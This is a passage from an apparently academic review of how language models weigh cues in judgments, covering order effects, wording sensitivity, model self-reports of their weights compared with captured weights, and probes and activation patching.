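| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

Both models and the people gave more weight to whatever came last. Asking for an interim rating made the order matter more. Instructions didn't solve the problem. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, but telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its effect by 0.39.

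The experiment doesn't give the two weights separately. If the guilty passage has strength $g$ and the innocent passage strength $h$, the difference in the last column is

$$(w_{\text{last}} - w_{\text{first}})(g + h)$$

A small gap in weights with strong evidence can give the same difference as a large gap with weak evidence. Researchers would have to vary the strength of each passage to tell the two cases apart.

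Bessis and colleagues repeated the test at a temperature of 0.2. The average ratings for each case and condition correlated with the original ones at 0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2. For GPT-4o this is good evidence that the order effect was still present, because I roughly calculate that the correlation would have been about 0.94 without it. GPT-5.2's order effect was so small compared with the differences between cases that the correlation could have been 0.989 even without it.

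Order effects vary widely between models. In the disputes between sources in *What Counts as Evidence*, changing the order of the text while controlling for the timing of the events shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points in one direction and InternVL3.5-14B's by 39 points in the other. The same change shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 0.2 points and Kimi-K2.6's by 1.0, so reading text in sequence does not necessarily produce an order effect.

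### Borderline cases

A few repeated runs are a poor way to find the cases a model is unsure about, though repeated runs are often used for this. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, wrote 310 requests for refunds, warranty repairs and the like, and had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decide each one four times. The decisions were split on 65 requests, but when the researchers collected 34 more decisions on each of these, only 24 of them still had approval rates between 25 and 75 percent. This is to be expected by chance, since a request that the model approves 90 percent of the time has a 34 percent chance of at least one rejection in four decisions.

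The other 41 requests were steadier on repeats but no steadier when the prompt changed. The researchers showed the model three similar past cases along with each request and changed only the decisions recorded for those cases. Changing the records from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 35 points for the 24 borderline requests and by 42 points for the other 41. This changes more than wording or order, since past decisions might be relevant. Still, a bank that chose applications for human review by how much the model's answers varied across repeated runs would have missed many that depended on what else was in the prompt.

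The facts of the past cases also mattered. When the researchers removed the recorded decisions, approval of the new request was less likely after past cases that deserved approval than after ones that deserved denial, by 24 points for DeepSeek. For example, a shower that runs cold after ten minutes seems minor beside a rental with no water at all. If the bank's model scores several applicants in one conversation, the weight it gives a debt may similarly depend on earlier applicants' debts.

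### Reporting weights with their spread

Researchers should therefore report how much captured weights vary across wordings. They can do this by fitting the regression separately for each wording and giving the average and range of each weight. Suppose four wordings give debt weights of −1.4, −1.1, −0.7 and −0.4 points per thousand dollars, each with a standard error of 0.1 from repeat variation and the choice of cases. The average is −0.9. If only these four wordings are of interest, the average has a standard error of about 0.05. If the average is used as an estimate for other wordings, its standard error is 0.22, because the weights have a standard deviation of 0.44 across wordings. With only four wordings, the 95 percent interval for that estimate runs from about −1.6 to −0.2.

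Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, because four give a very imprecise estimate of the spread, and suggests having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent. The same table should show whether any weight changes sign between wordings. Stable weights across two halves of the cases, as in JudgeProfile, don't replace this comparison between wordings if both halves use the same prompt. A noise ceiling from repeated runs doesn't replace it either, because the ceiling counts a wording effect as part of the policy. Messing adds that averaging within one design can't remove the effect of the chosen temperature or model, so researchers should report how the results change with each.

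Averaging can also hide configural judgment. Suppose that under a strict wording the bank's model approves only applicants with both a steady job and a clean record, while under a lenient wording it approves anyone with at least one of them:

| Applicant | Strict wording | Lenient wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady job only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clean record only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
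| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average policy is perfectly additive, and each advantage adds 0.5. Yet if the four kinds of applicant are equally common, a weighted sum explains only 67 percent of the variance under either wording. Each application goes through one prompt, so the average policy is never used to judge an applicant. To avoid this mistake, researchers should estimate the interaction under each wording and average its absolute size, after subtracting what noise alone would produce. The audit of Indian identities found a real case, in which the direction of some interactions changed with the wording.

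### Are models more consistent than people?

Lens model researchers found that people were inconsistent mostly from one trial to the next, like Goldberg's clinician who "has his days". *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier findings that people's consistency depends on how predictable the task is and tends to fall as the number of cues grows. The paper says that language models are often more consistent, and suggests that this is because they represent cues and weights more stably. It doesn't test that explanation, and a low temperature would produce the same repeatability even if the representations were no more stable.

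Other comparisons measure different things for people and models. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) reports an average internal consistency, meaning how strongly answers to related questions correlate, of 0.87 for models and 0.75 for people. A model that answered from a stereotype of an anxious person would score high on this measure, even if rewording the questions changed every answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a model judge agreed with itself 86 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, while earlier studies had found that different people agreed with each other 81 and 66 percent of the time. The comparable figure for models is the agreement between different models, which was 76 percent.

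Language models are probably more consistent than people when the prompts are identical. Many models repeat their ratings with a reliability above 0.9, compared with an average retest correlation of 0.78 for professionals in the lens model literature, although the tasks differ and people may remember their earlier answers. The case for models is much weaker when the order changes. In the criminal cases, GPT-5.2 was more consistent than people, but GPT-4o was not. The legal-format and complaint studies didn't test people on the same set of rewordings, so they can't show whether people would have been more consistent than the models.

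The kind of inconsistency also determines whether averaging helps. Averaging the ratings of Goldberg's clinicians improved their accuracy by removing random variation. Averaging many runs of one prompt would remove most of a model's variation between runs, but it would not remove any error due to the wording or order, which would be the same in every run.

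## Models' own reports and internal activity compared with captured weights

Asking a model how much each cue counts takes one question, while capturing its weights takes hundreds of judgments, ideally in several wordings. But the studies so far give little reason to rely on the model's answer. Freedman and Toni found that the attribute a model named matched the captured driver in only 61 percent of answers, and Claude Haiku labeled foreign-worker status highly important in more than half of the credit cases, although that cue's captured weight was small. Still, a report can disagree with a captured weight for several reasons, some unrelated to self-knowledge.

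### Asking people for their weights

Psychologists often had judges divide 100 points among the cues, then compared the points with the captured weights. In 1971 Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed such studies and concluded that the points and weights differed substantially. Judges tended to give too many points to minor cues and too few to the one or two that dominated their judgments. John and Edwards (1978) rejected that conclusion in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, citing many newer studies in which stated and captured weights agreed well. They also doubted that the older evidence had justified it.

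How well reported weights agree with captured weights depends partly on the measure. As John and Edwards point out, the weights 0.9999 and 0.0001 correlate perfectly with 0.5001 and 0.4999, although the first pair gives one cue almost no weight and the second weights both cues almost equally. Researchers can instead compare the totals that two sets of weights produce, but this test is too easy to pass when the cues are uncorrelated. In one of John and Edwards's examples, the true weights on four such cues are 0.40, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18. Equal weights give totals that correlate at 0.94 with the true ones, so a judge who gave every cue 25 points would seem to have excellent self-insight. The test is harder to pass when every option has some drawback, because the cues are then negatively correlated and the weights affect the totals more.

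Researchers can also test whether judges recognize their own policies. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues' policies. They were no better or worse at recognizing the policy they had stated than the one the researchers had captured statistically.

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes all such tests as a comparison of two reconstructions, one from a regression and one from the judge's own account. Errors in either will lower the agreement. If the captured weights have reliability $\rho_c$ and the stated ones $\rho_s$, random error alone gives

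$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_c\,\rho_s}$$

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, a judge with perfect self-knowledge would show a correlation of only 0.75.

The bank can score its model's report in the same way if it first puts both sets of weights on one scale. In the loan example, the full ranges of income, debt and job tenure change the weighted sum by 25, 20 and 16 points, or 41, 33 and 26 percent of the total. The question put to the model has to state these ranges because the percentages depend on them. If debts ran up to 50,000 dollars instead of 30,000, the same policy would give 31, 49 and 20 percent. The model should also give its report in a new conversation, where it can't infer the weights from its earlier scores.

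### Weights planted by training

Even a close match between a model's reported and captured weights may not reflect self-knowledge. A model that has never scored an application could guess that income helps and debt hurts. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by choosing weights at random and training models to use them.

They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and each decision-maker had five random weights between −100 and 100. Macbeth was therefore as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. With $\omega_i$ for the weights and $o_i$ for an option's attributes on a common scale, each decision-maker took the option with the higher value of

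$$U = \omega_1o_1 + \omega_2o_2 + \omega_3o_3 + \omega_4o_4 + \omega_5o_5$$

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the decision-makers' weights. They then captured each model's weights from 50 new choices per decision-maker. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute and averaged ten reports. Later they trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlations between reported and captured weights.

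| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Captured weights with planted weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Captured weights with reports from the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Captured weights with the trained model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The untrained models' reports had almost no relation to the planted preferences, so common sense can't explain the 0.54 and 0.50. After report training, the figures rose close to 0.80, which is roughly the best result for people that Plunkett and colleagues cite. But part of this gain could come from learning how to use the scale. If a model reported the size of each weight perfectly but left out the minus signs, its reports would correlate at about zero with weights spread evenly from −100 to 100. A few correct examples would teach it to include the signs.

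The report training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had planted. For 100 new decision-makers, the correlation between reported and captured weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are harder to interpret, because a model might use the same common sense to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean and to guess the weights.

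In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found signs of this when they repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models. Before training on preferences, all but the smallest model reported their weights more accurately than chance. Training then replaced the models' common-sense preferences with random ones. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to regain its earlier accuracy in reporting.

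With better training settings, the largest model did much better, but its reports became accurate later than its choices. After 1,000 training steps, its captured weights correlated at 0.82 with the planted ones, while its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the captured weights. After 3,000 steps, the first correlation had risen slightly to 0.92, and the second had jumped to 0.83. A model can therefore follow a policy well while describing it badly. In Gemma 4 models, accurate reports again appeared only at the larger of the two sizes tested, but they appeared as early as accurate choices.

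Planted weights remove several difficulties. A model can't guess them from common sense, the attributes vary independently, and the regression has the same form as the rule that generated the training choices. Researchers must still capture the weights the model learned, because training doesn't plant them exactly.

An accurate report doesn't show how the model produced it. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on choices may also have taught the models to describe the preferences correctly without inspecting what happens when they choose. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, say the experiment has strong controls against guessing, but they also distinguish stored self-knowledge from monitoring. An auditor who only needs a correct report may not care which of these produced it, but stored knowledge could become outdated when a prompt changes the policy,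 as the guidance did for some models in the court study. Researchers could test this by changing the weights through the prompt and checking whether the reports change with them.

### What a list of weights leaves out

Suppose the bank's model follows the if-then rule, under which debt matters only for low earners. If half of the applicants are low earners, debt has a captured weight of −1, and the model might report −1 too. The report would then match the captured weight, but both would leave out the interaction between debt and income.

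A correct account can also look like a failure of self-insight. The judge who approves applicants when two documents match has a captured weight of zero on each document. If this judge says that both documents matter equally, a researcher who compares that claim with the captured weights will find no support for it.

Both experiments with planted preferences used weighted sums, so neither tested whether models can report an interaction. A correlation of at least 0.9 between planted and captured weights doesn't guarantee that a model's decisions are close to linear, although Atkinson and colleagues treat it as a guarantee. The correlation only compares two lists of weights, so a model could match the planted list while also using interactions that the regression leaves out. The models didn't need interactions to fit the training choices, but this check wouldn't detect any they used.

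It would be better to ask the bank's model a conditional question, such as how many points an applicant would lose if debt rose from 10,000 to 30,000 dollars, first with an income of 30,000 dollars and then with 80,000. The two answers should differ under the if-then rule and be the same under the weighted sum. Researchers could give some invented decision-makers the if-then rule and others a weighted sum with the same captured weights, then check whether the reports distinguish them. Asking the model to describe its rule in its own words might also work. Slovic's stockbroker explained in a sentence why a dividend could be good or bad news, which would have been impossible to express by dividing 100 points among the cues.

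### Reports and choices inside the model

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for internal signs that accurate reports come from the same source as the choices. For each of 32 new characters, they trained two adapters (small sets of extra parameters) on the character's choices. They trained one on top of the version of Qwen3 that reported its weights accurately, and the other on top of the earlier version that chose well but reported its weights badly.

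The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The cosine similarity between these two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Reporting depended most on layer 38 of 64 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. Perhaps the inaccurate reporters' preferences entered the computation too late to reach the layers that put them into words.

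An experiment with a smaller model supports that explanation. Qwen3-14B couldn't report its weights when the researchers trained all 40 layers. Its reports were much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, which forced the model to store the preferences in those layers.

The adapter comparison is less conclusive than its 32 pairs might suggest. In the selected pairs, every accurate reporter was built on the later version and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, so another difference between the versions could explain the result. The similarity scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters also overlapped, so the method can't yet show whether a particular report is trustworthy. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with low similarity might be right without drawing on the source of its choices.

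### A second lens inside the model

Researchers can ask a model to describe its policy instead of capturing the policy from its judgments. With an open model, they can also examine the activations, the numbers that make up its internal states. Laubrock did this in *Represented but misread* by adding a second lens to Brunswik's scheme. The model encodes the cues in its activations in the first lens, then uses those activations to produce an answer in the second.

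A captured weight of zero has two possible explanations. If debt has no effect on the bank's scores, the model may have failed to encode the debt, or it may have encoded the debt without using it. The scores are the same in both cases, but a clearer application form would help only in the first. Asking the model to state the debt is a partial check, as in the experiments where models identified the more reliable source but ignored its record. However, the new question may change what the model encodes. Activations recorded during the original judgment can separate the two explanations without that problem.

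Laubrock tested the idea on judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The study compared six open models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. To measure encoding, it used linear probes. A probe is a regression that predicts the criterion from the activations $h_1$ to $h_n$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{human})} = b + v_1h_1 + v_2h_2 + \dots + v_nh_n$$

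Laubrock fitted the weights $v$ on some of the texts and tested them on others, keeping all versions of the same original in the same group. With shuffled labels, the probes did no better than chance.

The table compares the probes with the models' own answers. The measure, $d'$, is the distance in standard deviations between the typical evidence for AI texts and for human texts. It is zero at chance and negative when the evidence points the wrong way. A $d'$ of 1.35 means an AI text gets a higher AI score than a human text in 83 percent of pairs. All figures in the table are medians.

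| Texts | Probes | Answers before post-training | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.22 | −0.71 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.22 | −0.03 |

The activations contained information about authorship that the answers mostly did not reflect. Post-training lowered the $d'$ of the answers by 0.34 on average (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), but the effect varied widely between models and texts.

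For the chat messages, Laubrock also used the lens model equation to relate the models' answers to 34 properties of the texts. Most of the post-trained models had a matching index $G$ between −0.49 and −0.61, so they weighted the properties roughly opposite to their validity. These models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, but the AI messages in this collection used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the human ones.

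Most of the change was in the second lens. Probes fitted before post-training still worked afterwards on activations at the words of the text, losing at most 0.15 in $d'$ on average. At the position where the model produces its answer, they lost between 0.7 and 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network. Many of the probes at the text were already at their maximum, though, so they could have missed small changes in encoding there.

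Training can easily change the readout. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news articles to 20,000 ordinary training conversations. With the added judgments, the $d'$ of the model's answers rose from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper segments. On the chat messages, it fell from 0.04 to −0.58, because the signs of AI-written news don't indicate AI-written messages in the same way.

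### Two cues that a model must combine

Laubrock's study also tests in two ways how models combine cues. One test used a sentence stating that 20 or 80 percent of the texts came from an AI. By probability theory, raising the share from 20 to 80 percent should add $\ln 16$, or 2.77, to the log-odds of "AI" for every text. The ideal policy is therefore additive in log-odds, and any difference in the shift between texts is an interaction.

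Before post-training, the models shifted too little, by 0.18 to 1.40 on average, but by nearly the same amount for each text, with a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.33. After post-training, five of the six models shifted too much, by 3.67 to 10.93, and the standard deviation between texts reached 3.14. Post-training thus seems to have made these judgments less additive. Some of the increase may have occurred because the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general, which would enlarge any existing differences.

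The other test used geographic statements with "not", such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." If the city and country match, the plain statement is true and the negated one is false. Neither the match nor the "not" predicts truth by itself across both kinds of statement. This is the document-matching rule in another form, and a weighted sum would fail completely.

Before post-training, the Apertus model judged the plain statements almost perfectly but had a $d'$ of −0.88 on the negated ones, so a matching city and country pushed its answer toward "true" even when the statement contained "not". After supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn to imitate example answers, $d'$ on the negated statements rose to 4.54, the highest possible value. The match then pushed the answer toward "true" in plain statements and toward "false" in negated ones, which is a crossover interaction. OLMo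 2 improved from 0.80 to 3.36, while two other models had judged the negated statements perfectly from the start.

Probes decoded the truth of the negated statements perfectly in all six models, even before post-training. Laubrock concludes that the models had already combined the fact with the negation and that some of them failed to use the result. But Laubrock fitted and tested these probes only on statements containing "not", so a probe can succeed by detecting whether the city and country match and reversing the answer, even if the model never combined the fact with the negation.

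Another of Laubrock's results fits this simpler reading. In the early versions of Apertus and OLMo 2, probes fitted to the plain statements tended to misclassify the negated ones ($d'$ of −1.43 and −1.28). After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe tended to classify them correctly (3.05 and 0.69). A better test of whether a model encodes the combination would be to fit one linear probe to equal numbers of plain and negated statements. That probe could succeed only if the activations already contained the combination in a linearly readable form.

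### From decoding a cue to changing it

A successful probe doesn't show that the judgment depends on the cue, because models may encode many things about a text that never affect a particular answer. A probe can also succeed with little or no processing by the model. Simple word counts separated Laubrock's chat messages better than the probes did, and a probe on the input to the first layer, before any processing, had a $d'$ of 1.48. If an application states the debt, a probe will probably find it in the activations whether or not the score depends on it. A probe for debt might also be detecting income if the two are correlated in the cases used to fit it.

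To test whether an answer depends on particular activations, researchers have to change them and see whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they record a state from one run and insert it into another. Laubrock inserted states from the fine-tuned models into the earlier versions as both processed the same negated statement. In OLMo 2, replacing only the states at the statement's words transferred 82 percent of the improvement at layer 12 of 32. In Apertus, the same replacement never transferred more than 23 percent, but replacing the states after the statement transferred 96 percent by layer 10. So in OLMo 2, fine-tuning had changed how the model encoded the statement itself, which shows that post-training can change the first lens.

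These exchanges show where two versions of a model differ, but they don't vary the two cues separately. To establish an interaction between encoded cues, a researcher would need four runs. For the bank's model, the prompt could describe an applicant who earns 30,000 dollars, owes 10,000 and has four years in the job. One run would leave the activations alone, one would replace the encoded income with that of someone earning 80,000, one would replace the encoded debt with that of someone owing 30,000, and one would replace both. If the subscripts show whether income and debt have been replaced, the interaction is

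$$\Delta = S_{11} - S_{10} - S_{01} + S_{00}$$

Under the if-then rule, this is 88 − 88 − 3 + 43 = 40, the same difference between differences the researcher would find by rewriting the application.

A nonzero result wouldn't be enough by itself. Each replacement should affect the score about as much as changing that cue in the text, and probes in later layers should show that it left the other cue unchanged. The researcher would also need to rule out general disruption, because two replacements may push the activations into a state that no real prompt produces. Some of Laubrock's combined models, for example, performed better or worse than both of the versions they came from. As a control, the researcher could replace two cues that don't interact in ordinary scores, which should give a $\Delta$ near zero.

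The choice of layer matters too. If the model has already combined income and debt by that layer, replacing what looks like income may also replace part of the combination. Repeating the four runs at different layers would help show where the model combines them.

The statements about cities would suit such a test. A researcher could write the plain version as "The city of Bokaro is indeed in India", so that "indeed" is in the same position as "not", and then swap the model's internal states for that word and for the country separately. If the model combines the two cues correctly, either swap alone should reverse its answer, and making both swaps should restore the original answer.
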